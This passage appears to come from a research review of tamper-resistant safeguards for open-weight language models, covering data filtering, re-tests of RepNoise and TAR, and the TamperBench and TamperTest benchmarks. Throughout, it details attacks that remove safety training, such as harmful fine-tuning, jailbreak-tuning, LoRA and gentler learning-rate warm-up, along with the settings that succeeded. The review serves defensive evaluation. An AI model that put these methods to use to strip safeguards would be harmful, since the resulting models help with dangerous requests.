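An attacker can overcome even this much resistance with little compute. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same experiment as showing that full recovery takes up to 10,000 steps, and estimate that such a run costs about $50 in GPU time. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not a lot, since someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

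They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a research proxy. But the WMDP papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so an attacker seeking similar material would mainly have to choose which papers to use. The value of filtering depends heavily on how much expert effort it takes to build a useful dataset, which is still unknown.

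### Information in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. An attacker could therefore use a search tool to give a filtered model the information it lacks, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with such a tool could also read the results without the model.

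Representation rerouting covers this gap because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Filtered models that had also gone through rerouting often failed to answer even when given the abstract. The combination was also more resistant than filtering alone to perturbations of the model's activations and to prompts with 16 worked examples. It may have helped slightly against fine-tuning. But every combination of defenses failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

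O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information to the training data. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect facts, then mixed the results into the annealing phase. This slowed fine-tuning attacks slightly on the multiple-choice test, but often raised hazardous-knowledge scores on other tests. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

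### Facts and dispositions

Filtering suits knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It is less suited to removing a willingness to comply with abusive requests, which a model can learn from almost any text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this distinction on two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters, one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After about 1,200 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. It was also much easier to jailbreak with worked examples in the prompt. These are small models, but the result fits the view that a model has to recognize harmful requests to refuse them.

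The two models came from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, where filtering is only one part of a larger method. The method also does the following:

- rewrites harmful web text to add context about why it is harmful
- turns harmful prompts into conversations that end in a refusal
- adds educational text about ethics
- marks harmful passages with a tag, which lets the developer steer the model away from such text when it generates answers

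Maini and colleagues report that the full method reduced the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4% without reducing performance on standard benchmarks. This kind of safety pretraining deliberately preserves knowledge of the harmful subject, so an attacker can still draw on it, as with ordinary refusal training. Someone with the weights can also run the model without the steering. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses several of the same interventions and varies when they begin during pretraining.

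### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents also removes harmless text, and a few hazardous sentences can survive in a document that is mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier labeled each token, and training ignored the model's predictions on medical tokens. In one version, training also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

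Token filtering harmed ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability, and its advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. The document-filtered model did as well on this measure as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less compute. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored near chance.

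The gains under fine-tuning were smaller. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo the placeholder version as to undo the unlearning method RMU. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, well below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments differ in subject, model size and safeguards. Rathi and Radford also measured how well the model predicted medical text rather than how many questions it answered.

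Token filtering made it easier to train refusals. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The placeholder version refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused both kinds at similar rates. A model may only need to detect that a subject is unfamiliar in order to refuse questions about it. That would explain why leaving out medical text did not have the same effect as leaving out toxic text.

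### Filtering decisions and larger models

A developer has to choose what to filter before pretraining, and can correct a mistake only by training the model again. Filtering therefore can't help models that already exist, and labeling errors matter more than they would in a defense that could be easily repeated. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative, selective gradient masking, which confines what the model learns from hazardous text to designated weights that the developer can then remove. Hazardous examples that had not been labeled as hazardous also tended to update those weights. In tests with imperfect labels, masking removed the unwanted knowledge better than filtering did.

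The models in these experiments are far less capable than frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP biology questions. That model scored 43% on the robust version, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. These experiments can't rule out that a more capable model would work out more of the missing material from related text.

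Rathi and Radford found that, before an attack, filtering suppresses the targeted knowledge more in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Roland and colleagues that found the same in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. The trend after an attack is mixed, since larger models needed fewer fine-tuning tokens, relative to the size of their pretraining, to recover medical ability.

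Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Performance on non-viral proteins barely changed, but larger models lost more performance on viral proteins and needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover it. Even so, restoring the largest model's predictions on viral sequences took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU and cost $47–79.

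Filtering can also leave useful signals behind. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, including animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) nevertheless found that a linear probe trained on 37 examples could predict the virulence of influenza viruses from the model's activations.

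### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

Filtering normally discards the documents it removes, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of them in training. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting the removed documents. Maximizing this prediction loss had caused problems for Booster and TAR, but in *DETER* the ordinary steps in between kept the damage to general abilities small.

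Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as the target. The table gives results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make the model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The changes in loss are relative to the unfiltered model, and a positive number means worse performance.

| Method | Change in loss on general text | Change in loss on biology questions | Tokens to recover |
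|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the number of tokens needed by about 20, compared with 3 in a 113-million-parameter model. With document filtering alone, the number fell slightly as the models grew, from 130,000 to 100,000. Suppression's advantage lasted less well on medical exam questions, where a longer attack left the suppressed model no better protected than the token-filtered one.

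Two million tokens is still less than 1% of the text the attacker used in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their training data to get this result, and they have not tested the method on hazardous knowledge or on models above about a billion parameters.

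## Independent re-tests of RepNoise and TAR

Most of the evidence that RepNoise and TAR resist harmful fine-tuning comes from the researchers who designed them. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked the released models again in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* to learn whether the defenses hold and how easily a test of such a defense can go wrong. They chose RepNoise and TAR because the papers introducing them clearly state which attacker they assume and what would count as failure.

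The re-tests assumed the same attacker, who changes the weights only by fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues compare this limit to the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Claims about a defense can be similarly narrow, but the defense then has to hold against every attack within those limits.

The main new attack on TAR took about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, the same as the original attack it modified. The new attacks on RepNoise took less than half as many operations as the largest original attack on it.

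### Running the same attack again

In the original tests of RepNoise, no main attack on the Llama-2 model raised the harmfulness score above 0.13. The test program kept the attacker's examples in a fixed order and always picked the model's most likely next token, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack on the released model five times with different random seeds. They kept the original program, data and settings, and changed only the order of the examples.

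The published scores fell within the range of the new ones. But at the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as the undefended model, which had reached about 0.73 in the original tests. An attacker whose first run failed would only have to shuffle the data and try again.

TAR had the same weakness. Qi and colleagues repeated three 1,000-step attacks on the biosecurity model, whose forget accuracy started near the 25% expected from guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Over five seeds, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, compared with about 71% for the model without TAR. The data-loading bug in the original program had hidden the variation between seeds.

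### Repairing the attack program

An attack can also fail because it is poorly implemented. The program used to attack RepNoise trained the model to predict every token in each example, including the question and the padding that fills short examples to a fixed length, although an attacker needs only the answers. Qi and colleagues rebuilt the attack with a widely used fine-tuning program from Hugging Face and computed the loss on the answers alone. The attack then made the RepNoise model as harmful as the undefended one, and its results varied less from run to run.

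The new version also sampled the model's answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token, so this comparison is not perfectly controlled. But the conclusion does not depend on this comparison, because the original program had already broken the defense under some seeds.

Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the items in the RepNoise test set appeared in the data used for the defense and the attacks. It is hard to say which side this helped, because both the defender and the attacker had trained on those items. Qi and colleagues therefore assembled 4,986 new attack examples and 699 new test questions from BeaverTails, with no overlap. After this attack, the defended and undefended models did not differ significantly.

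With TAR, too, the standard program gave more stable and more successful attacks than the original one.

### A gentler start to the attack

The most informative attack on TAR came from studying why some of the original attacks had failed. Tamirisa and colleagues had designed TAR to keep the attacker's loss high throughout training. But when Qi and colleagues plotted the loss in the failed attacks, they saw a sharp spike within the first few steps, caused by extremely large gradients. They suspect these gradients cause oversized updates that wreck the model before it can learn anything.

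If so, smaller early updates should defeat the defense. One of the original attacks raised its learning rate gradually over the first 30 steps and then held it constant. The new version raised it over 100 steps and then lowered it gradually, so at the fifth step it used 5% of the full learning rate instead of about 17%. With this change, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack restored most of the hazardous knowledge in every run. The original attack's results had varied widely between runs, and it had sometimes failed.

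TAR may therefore work more like SpecDef, which deliberately makes training unstable, than intended. This protection is weak because people routinely stabilize training. Gradually raising the learning rate and then gradually lowering it is common in ordinary fine-tuning, and someone could do this without knowing that the model had a defense.

Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found that LoRA largely broke TAR in one configuration, and Qi and colleagues confirmed it. Qi and colleagues criticize the TAR paper for not emphasizing this in its security claims, even though an attacker who can fine-tune a model can also use LoRA.

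### Asking the same question in another format

One failure required no fine-tuning. The usual WMDP test gives the model a bare multiple-choice question and counts as its answer whichever of A, B, C or D the model rates most likely as the next token. The first released version of TAR's biosecurity model scored 24.0% on this test, which suggested that the knowledge was gone.

Chat models normally receive questions wrapped in a template that marks the user's turn and the start of the reply. When Qi and colleagues added Llama-3's template, the model usually answered in sentences, so the probability that its reply began with a given answer letter no longer measured its knowledge. They had GPT-4o and, separately, human readers extract the chosen answer from the full text. The model scored above 45% with either method.

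A smaller change, adding the standard beginning-of-text marker before the bare question, had nearly as large an effect. It raised the defended model's accuracy from 24.0% to 39.8%, but the undefended model's only from 71.1% to 73.2%. A low score on one version of a test can therefore mean that the model handles that prompt format badly, even if it still knows the subject.

### Damage to ordinary output

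The original knowledge experiments measured general ability mainly with MMLU, on which TAR lowered scores by about ten points. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on both released versions of the biosecurity model, before any attack. They tested each model with two prompt formats and kept the more favorable result. In the table, BBH is a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, HumanEval tests programming, and SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI measure the share of harmful requests the model fulfils.

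| Test | Undefended | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

MMLU scores didn't reflect most of the damage because the test only requires a model to rank four letters. GSM8K, BBH and HumanEval require several coherent lines, and the TAR models often produced strings of unrelated word fragments instead. A drop from 74% to 5% of grade-school math problems solved fails the stability condition by a wide margin.

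The last two rows show that training the model to forget one hazardous subject made it more likely to help with other harmful requests, possibly because the new training overwrote its refusals.

The damage was worst near the suppressed subject. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked them by hand. They then measured how unnatural the answers were by calculating their perplexity under GPT-2, a small language model. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model and 16.4 for the second version of TAR. With the beginning-of-text marker added, the figures were 3.4 and 91.6. Perplexity is a rough guide, since repetitive text can have low perplexity, but the printed examples clearly show the damage. When asked to define enzymes, the model returned fragments in several alphabets.

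### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

RepNoise and TAR are both meant to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues propose a test of whether the methods succeed. If the information is gone, training on data that does not contain it should not bring it back.

Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions, on BeaverTails and on two other sets of requests. This happened both with obedience examples like those from 2023 and with ordinary instructions selected from Alpaca. Training the TAR model on the text that the defender had wanted it to keep restored most of its accuracy on hazardous biology. With some settings and seeds, it also restored accuracy on chemical security and cybersecurity.

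The results for TAR are stronger evidence than those for RepNoise because TAR was meant to suppress facts, and unrelated text seems unlikely to teach a model enough to answer expert questions on virology. RepNoise was meant to stop a model from answering harmful questions, and obedience training could change that behavior without supplying or uncovering any facts. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* passed a similar test, in which training on Wikipedia text did not change their hazardous knowledge.

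These results also weaken the more modest argument that the two defenses at least protect careless users, because those users are the most likely to train on harmless data with standard settings.

### Averages and the worst case

The original TAR paper tested 28 attacks and reported the average result. Suppose a defender tests ten attacks, of which nine leave forget accuracy at 25% and one restores it to 70%. The average is (9 × 25 + 70) / 10 = 29.5%, which looks close to guessing. But an attacker who can run all ten will keep the model that scores 70%, so the defense has failed against that attacker, and the other nine attempts only added to the compute used.

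The average also depends on which attacks the defender includes. If the defender adds ten more variants of the attacks that failed, the average drops to 27.25%, although the model is no safer. Something like this happened with TAR, whose biosecurity tests included many variants of one attack and only two that used LoRA.

Averaging over random seeds has the same drawback. An attack that works in one run out of five has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

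Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns ordinary users who might weaken a model by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns someone trying to break it. An average is still the right measure of average-case safety, because careless users do not search for the most damaging setting. But the average should then cover the training that such users actually do, and a list of attacks on hazardous biology does not cover it.

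### The designers' response and the narrower claim

Tamirisa and Rosati both discussed the re-tests with Qi and colleagues and gave feedback on the manuscript. After Qi and colleagues had evaluated the first TAR model, Tamirisa and colleagues released the second version and asked that the re-test use it. They had found that the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities contained a lot of biology text, so training had protected some of the knowledge it was supposed to suppress. In the new version, accuracy on hazardous biology stayed between 24% and 28% under all four prompt formats. However, this version could no longer answer basic biology questions, and the attacks with new seeds and a gentler start broke it too.

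Tamirisa and colleagues then narrowed their claim. In the earlier version of the paper, they described safeguards that attackers could not remove "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning" and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the current version, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps, assume an attacker with a limited budget, such as 500 steps, and average each attack's results over repeated seeds. They also thank the researchers who ran the re-tests.

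The narrower claim still has some support. Under the same set of attacks, TAR kept far more hazardous knowledge suppressed than RMU did. Qi and colleagues also found that TAR makes some fine-tuning configurations less likely to succeed. Their attacks ran for 1,000 steps, twice the revised budget, so they do not directly refute the 500-step figure. TAR can therefore make an attack harder for someone who picks an unsuitable configuration and gives up early. The evidence does not show that it stops someone who picks an effective configuration for those 500 steps, and an attacker who can do one such run can usually do several.

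The response on RepNoise was less visible, perhaps because Rosati and colleagues had already reported several ways to defeat it and so had less to retract. But their main table showed RepNoise holding against every attack, and in the re-test it did not reliably hold even under that table's settings.

### Several hundred steps

Rosati is also a co-author of a broader study, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). It tested unlearning and safety fine-tuning methods against attacks that change only the prompt and attacks that change the weights or internal activations. Resistance to these attacks depended on a small number of underlying factors. The success of some tampering attacks also correlated with that of prompt attacks the evaluators had held back.

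Such a correlation makes tampering tests useful even for developers who never release their weights. Developers cannot test against jailbreaks that do not exist yet, but a model whose safeguards are easily removed by fine-tuning may also be more vulnerable to new jailbreaks. The case for testing open-weight models is simpler, since attackers can tamper with them directly.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws on both studies and about a dozen others to assess progress in tamper-resistant training. Papers that propose defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues put the best resistance at only around several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers run the attacks. Methods not designed to resist tampering usually fail within dozens of steps. Defenses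 that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

Dan Hendrycks, one of TAR's senior authors, and Frank Rudzicz, a co-author of RepNoise, co-wrote the 2026 paper, so its estimate does not come only from critics of the defenses.

The estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, and its units are easy to misread. A step uses one batch of examples, and batches vary in size. The main RepNoise attack used batches of four, so its 10,000 examples took 2,500 steps. Most of the repeated TAR attacks used batches of 64, so 1,000 steps covered 64,000 examples, or more than ten passes over about 6,000 texts. A claim of resistance to "500 steps" or "10,000 examples" is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and the length of the texts.

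Casper and colleagues note that even resistance to thousands of steps might not deter many attackers, because an attack that long may still take little time and money. They suggest training against a wider variety of attacks, or running tamper-resistance training for much longer or during pretraining. They also acknowledge that training applied after pretraining may be fundamentally unable to make some knowledge inaccessible.

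### Rules for testing a defense

Qi and colleagues turned their case studies into recommendations for anyone who evaluates a defense of this kind:

- Repeat each attack with several random seeds and report the worst result. Five runs are a minimum rather than a guarantee, since they miss an attack that works one time in ten about 59% of the time.
- Use attack programs that many people have already tested, so that a bug in the attack does not pass for a strength of the defense.
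- State which tools and what budget the attacker has, then search that whole space, including the data, learning rate, warm-up, number of steps and choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. If the search would take too much compute, narrow the claim to what the tests covered.
- Design some attacks specifically for the defense, based on how it works.
- Before any attack, measure a broad range of abilities and of safety behaviors, including ones that the defense was not meant to change.
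- Before claiming that a model has unlearned something, change the format of the questions and fine-tune the model on unrelated data.

Casper and colleagues propose testing more than fine-tuning. Safety can also weaken when someone prunes a model (deletes some of its weights), merges it with another model, stores its weights at lower precision (quantization), or trains a second model on its outputs (distillation). Researchers have not yet studied these as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. As far as Casper and colleagues know, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

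Following all of these rules would take a lot of compute, because each added setting multiplies the number of possible attacks. Nobody yet knows which combinations a tester can safely skip. Hossain and colleagues built the toolkit TamperBench to provide a shared set of attacks, so that each research team at least doesn't have to choose its own.

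## Many defenses under one test protocol

TamperBench applies the same attacks and measurements to every model, so its results are easier to compare than figures from separate papers. Hossain and colleagues used it to test 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had released with a defense applied. They also implemented seven defenses themselves and applied each to three models, which added 21 defended models to the test. They assume an attacker who has the weights and wants a model that answers harmful requests without losing its general abilities.

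### Searching for the most damaging settings

The benchmark includes nine attacks:

- Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text, either by changing every weight or with LoRA. They represent accidental damage.
- Three fine-tune it on harmful examples, using full fine-tuning, LoRA or a French translation of the data.
- Three use jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak prompt to every harmful training example so that the model learns to comply when it sees that prompt.
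- The embedding attack leaves the weights unchanged and optimizes a set of vectors that enter the model along with the request.

Each fine-tuning attack uses 1,350 training examples. For every pair of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program runs 40 trials with different learning rates, prompt formats and numbers of training steps (up to 1,024). It uses the results of earlier trials to choose settings for later ones. With 21 models and eight fine-tuning attacks, this comes to 6,720 training runs. The embedding attack takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so Hossain and colleagues ran it with fixed settings.

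After the 40 trials, they discard any that exceeded the 10% limit on MMLU-Pro loss and report the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. Suppose a model scores 45% on MMLU-Pro, so that an attacked copy must score at least 40.5%, and three trials give these results:

| Trial | StrongREJECT | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 44% |
| B | 0.80 | 42% |
| C | 0.90 | 20% |

The TamperBench result would be 0.80. A tester who ran only trial A would instead conclude that the model resists the attack, and one who ignored MMLU-Pro would report 0.90 for a model that has lost most of its abilities.

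Both errors occur in practice. The re-tests of RepNoise and TAR showed that a few poorly chosen attack settings can make a weak defense look strong. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on MMLU-Pro, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on it, down from 59%.

The limit is relative to the defended model's score, so it ignores any damage that the defense has already done. If a defense lowers MMLU-Pro from 45% to 20%, an attacked copy only has to score 18%. A low harmfulness score therefore means little without the defended model's MMLU-Pro score before the attack.

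### Results across the 21 models

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within the limit on MMLU-Pro. The highest (worst-case) score from any attack was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their average over the malicious attacks was 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker would not have to be lucky in choosing a method.

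One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with a mean harmfulness score of 0.84. Plain harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, at 0.82 when it changed every weight and 0.81 with LoRA. The embedding attack had comparatively little effect on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Fine-tuning on harmless text also raised harmfulness, though much less than the malicious attacks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two harmless attacks and 0.85 after the malicious ones.

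Small models can look more resistant than they are. Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base, but the two models refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

Ordinary safety training had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. After attacks, Qwen3 models with post-training (the instruction and safety phase) scored somewhat lower than their base versions, while post-trained Llama-3 models scored higher than theirs. The base and instruction-tuned versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model refused equally often after an attack, but the instruction-tuned version wrote slightly better answers.

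### Defended models released by other researchers

The five released models are all variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each uses a different defense: representation rerouting, CRL, TAR, latent adversarial training, and ReFAT. ReFAT trains the model while simulating the removal of its internal refusal signal.

Of the five defenses, only TAR clearly lowered worst-case harmfulness, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. After malicious attacks, it refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model and 9–13% for the other four defenses.

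But the released TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this drop comes from answer format, because 22% of the model's responses wrote out an answer without the letter that the grading program looks for. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the loss to this problem, although regrading the full responses with a language model raised the score by only 6 points, to 24%. By either estimate, most of the loss came from wrong answers.

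How much TAR helps also depends on the grader. The main results use GPT-4o mini. When Hossain and colleagues regraded the answers with a smaller model trained to score harmfulness, TAR averaged 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. This gap is much larger than in the worst-case figures, but regrading doesn't change TAR's loss of capability.

CRL kept its MMLU-Pro score at about 0.45 but gave almost no protection from a malicious attacker. Its worst-case score was 0.87, and its average over malicious attacks was the same as the undefended model's. It did help against harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average from 0.35 to 0.26. In an earlier version of the paper (February 2026), Hossain and colleagues called CRL, under the name Triplet, a leading alignment-stage defense. In the later version, they instead conclude that current defenses largely fail.

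### Defenses rebuilt for the benchmark

Hossain and colleagues tested their own implementations of seven defenses on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two of the defenses are new here. CTRL rewrites the training data into text that is more predictable to the model, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. RSN-Tune finds neurons that respond to harmful requests, leaves out those that matter for general tasks, and trains the rest to produce refusals. The comparison covers harmfulness and capability but not the compute each defense takes.

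| Defense | Average harmfulness after malicious attacks | Capability before attack |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | – |
| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two models | – |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still at least 0.70 | MMLU-Pro of 0.07–0.09 on the Llama models, down from 0.38–0.46 |

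MMLU-Pro questions have ten answer choices, so random guessing scores about 10%. The Llama models with CTRL or T-Vaccine did no better. The T-Vaccine model often copied one of the worked examples in the prompt or stopped before giving an answer. When the prompt contained no examples, it refused too often or answered wrongly. The original experiments tested only the customer's task, so they could not have revealed this damage.

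CTRL's rewriting probably did not cause the loss in score. Hossain and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same data mix without the rewriting, and it scored even lower, at 0.03. The choice of data or the training settings may therefore have caused the loss.

A faulty implementation could also make a defense look weak, so Hossain and colleagues first checked each defense under easier conditions. Their T-Vaccine model had a harmful score of 7% under the original attack with 10% harmful data, better than the published 15%. Booster reduced the StrongREJECT score of an attacked Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03. CRL, which is designed for attacks that leave the weights fixed, cut the success rate of a prompt attack from 15% to 5%. RSN-Tune was the exception and did not improve safety in their tests with either the new implementation or the original code. Bugs are therefore unlikely to explain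 why most of the other defenses failed under the full search.

The SDD result matters for self-destructing models in general. In the checks, SDD protected a model from an attack with ten examples, and attacks with 50 and 100 examples lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score, which is how SDD is meant to work. But the main comparison includes only attacked models that kept at least 90% of their MMLU-Pro score. The search therefore found settings that made the SDD model almost as harmful as an undefended one without triggering that loss of capability.

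### A weaker attack and the original claims

Several of these defenses were designed for weaker attackers than the one in the main tests. Hossain and colleagues therefore added a LoRA attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data is harmful. They used it to tune two defenses, Booster and a simplified version of TAR called TAR-V, which simulates a single attack step instead of 64. The procedure was as follows:

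1. Run 40 trials of the weaker attack on the undefended model and keep the most damaging settings.
2. Run 30 trials of the defense with different settings and keep the model that best withstands that attack.
3. Search again for the most damaging weak and strong attacks on the tuned model.

The last step matters because a defense tuned against one fixed attack might fail if the attacker changes the settings. With tuned defenses, harmfulness after the weaker attack fell as follows.

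| Model | Defense | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Booster | 0.56 → 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | Booster | 0.56 → 0.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR-V | 0.39 → 0.22 |

Tuning also reduced the capability loss in five of six cases. With default settings, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points, compared with 8 after tuning. But tuning made little difference against the strong LoRA attack, where every defended model still scored at least 0.82.

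The difference in size between the two attacks explains much of this contrast. The weaker attack runs for 64 steps of 16 examples each, so it covers 1,024 examples, of which about 20 are harmful. The strong attack can run for 1,024 steps on harmful data alone, which comes to 16,384 harmful examples, counting repeats, or about 800 times as many.

The original claim for Booster is therefore compatible with its failure in TamperBench. Huang and colleagues designed Booster for customers whose data is mostly benign, not for someone who trains on harmful data alone. It can help when the data is mostly benign, although the result for Llama-3-8B shows that it works better on some models than others. The same explanation fits T-Vaccine.

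TAR was designed with open-weight attackers in mind, so it needs a different explanation. Its original tests had already shown only a modest benefit for refusals. When Hossain and colleagues repeated the five attacks from those tests, their TAR model averaged 0.717 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.760 for the undefended model. The benefit in the full search was similarly small, from 0.85 to 0.79.

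### Gaps in the benchmark

Hossain and colleagues used the settings from each original paper for all but the two tuned defenses, with a few changes. They trained CTRL for 5 passes instead of 50, because 50 caused severe forgetting, and raised SDD's learning rate because the published one had little effect. Settings chosen for one model often don't suit another, so some defenses could probably do better than these results suggest, especially on capability.

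Forty trials may miss an attack's best settings, and an attacker can also collect more data. In a separate LoRA test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best StrongREJECT score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. The worst-case figures therefore probably understate what an attacker could achieve.

Most of the models tested have at most 8 billion parameters. Shorter searches on two larger models without defenses suggest that size offers no protection. Harmful LoRA fine-tuning raised the score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 (0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version) and that of Qwen3-32B to 0.86 (0.81 for Qwen3-8B). Nobody has run the same search on defended models of that size.

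The tests also measure only whether a model refuses. They do not cover filtered pretraining data or the defenses RepNoise, SEAM and SpecDef. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* shows that resistance to fine-tuning does not imply resistance to manipulation without training.

### Scoring the whole course of an attack

TamperBench measures a model before and after an attack. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) argues that this misses how long a safeguard lasts. A model that stays safe for 400 steps is harder to attack than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

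They fine-tune each model for 500 steps on biology data and test it every 100 steps. Safety is the model's error rate on WMDP's biology questions, and capability is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and ARC (school science questions). The tamper resistance score at step t is

TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

and the tamper resistance integral, or TRI, is the area under this score over the whole attack. The published values only make sense if the full attack counts as one unit of time, in which case the integral is simply the average score.

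Suppose two models start with a safety of 0.7 and a capability of 0.6, for a score of 0.42. The attack eventually lowers each model's safety to 0.3 and leaves capability unchanged, for a score of 0.18. Model A fails within the first 100 steps and model B only in the last 100.

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
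| Model B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

A test before and after the attack would give both models the same result, but model B's integral is twice as high.

Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety and capability at each step because a model has to be safe and capable at the same time. Suppose a model has a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.1 for the first half of the attack, and the reverse for the second half. Averaging each measure separately and then multiplying would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying at each step gives 0.09 throughout, which better reflects that the model was never safe and capable at once.

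TAR came last among the eleven models they tested, with a TRI of 0.145 or 0.161 (the paper gives both figures). Its average safety was high, at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means the model answered about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It was probably failing to give valid answers, which fits the format problems that Hossain and colleagues found.

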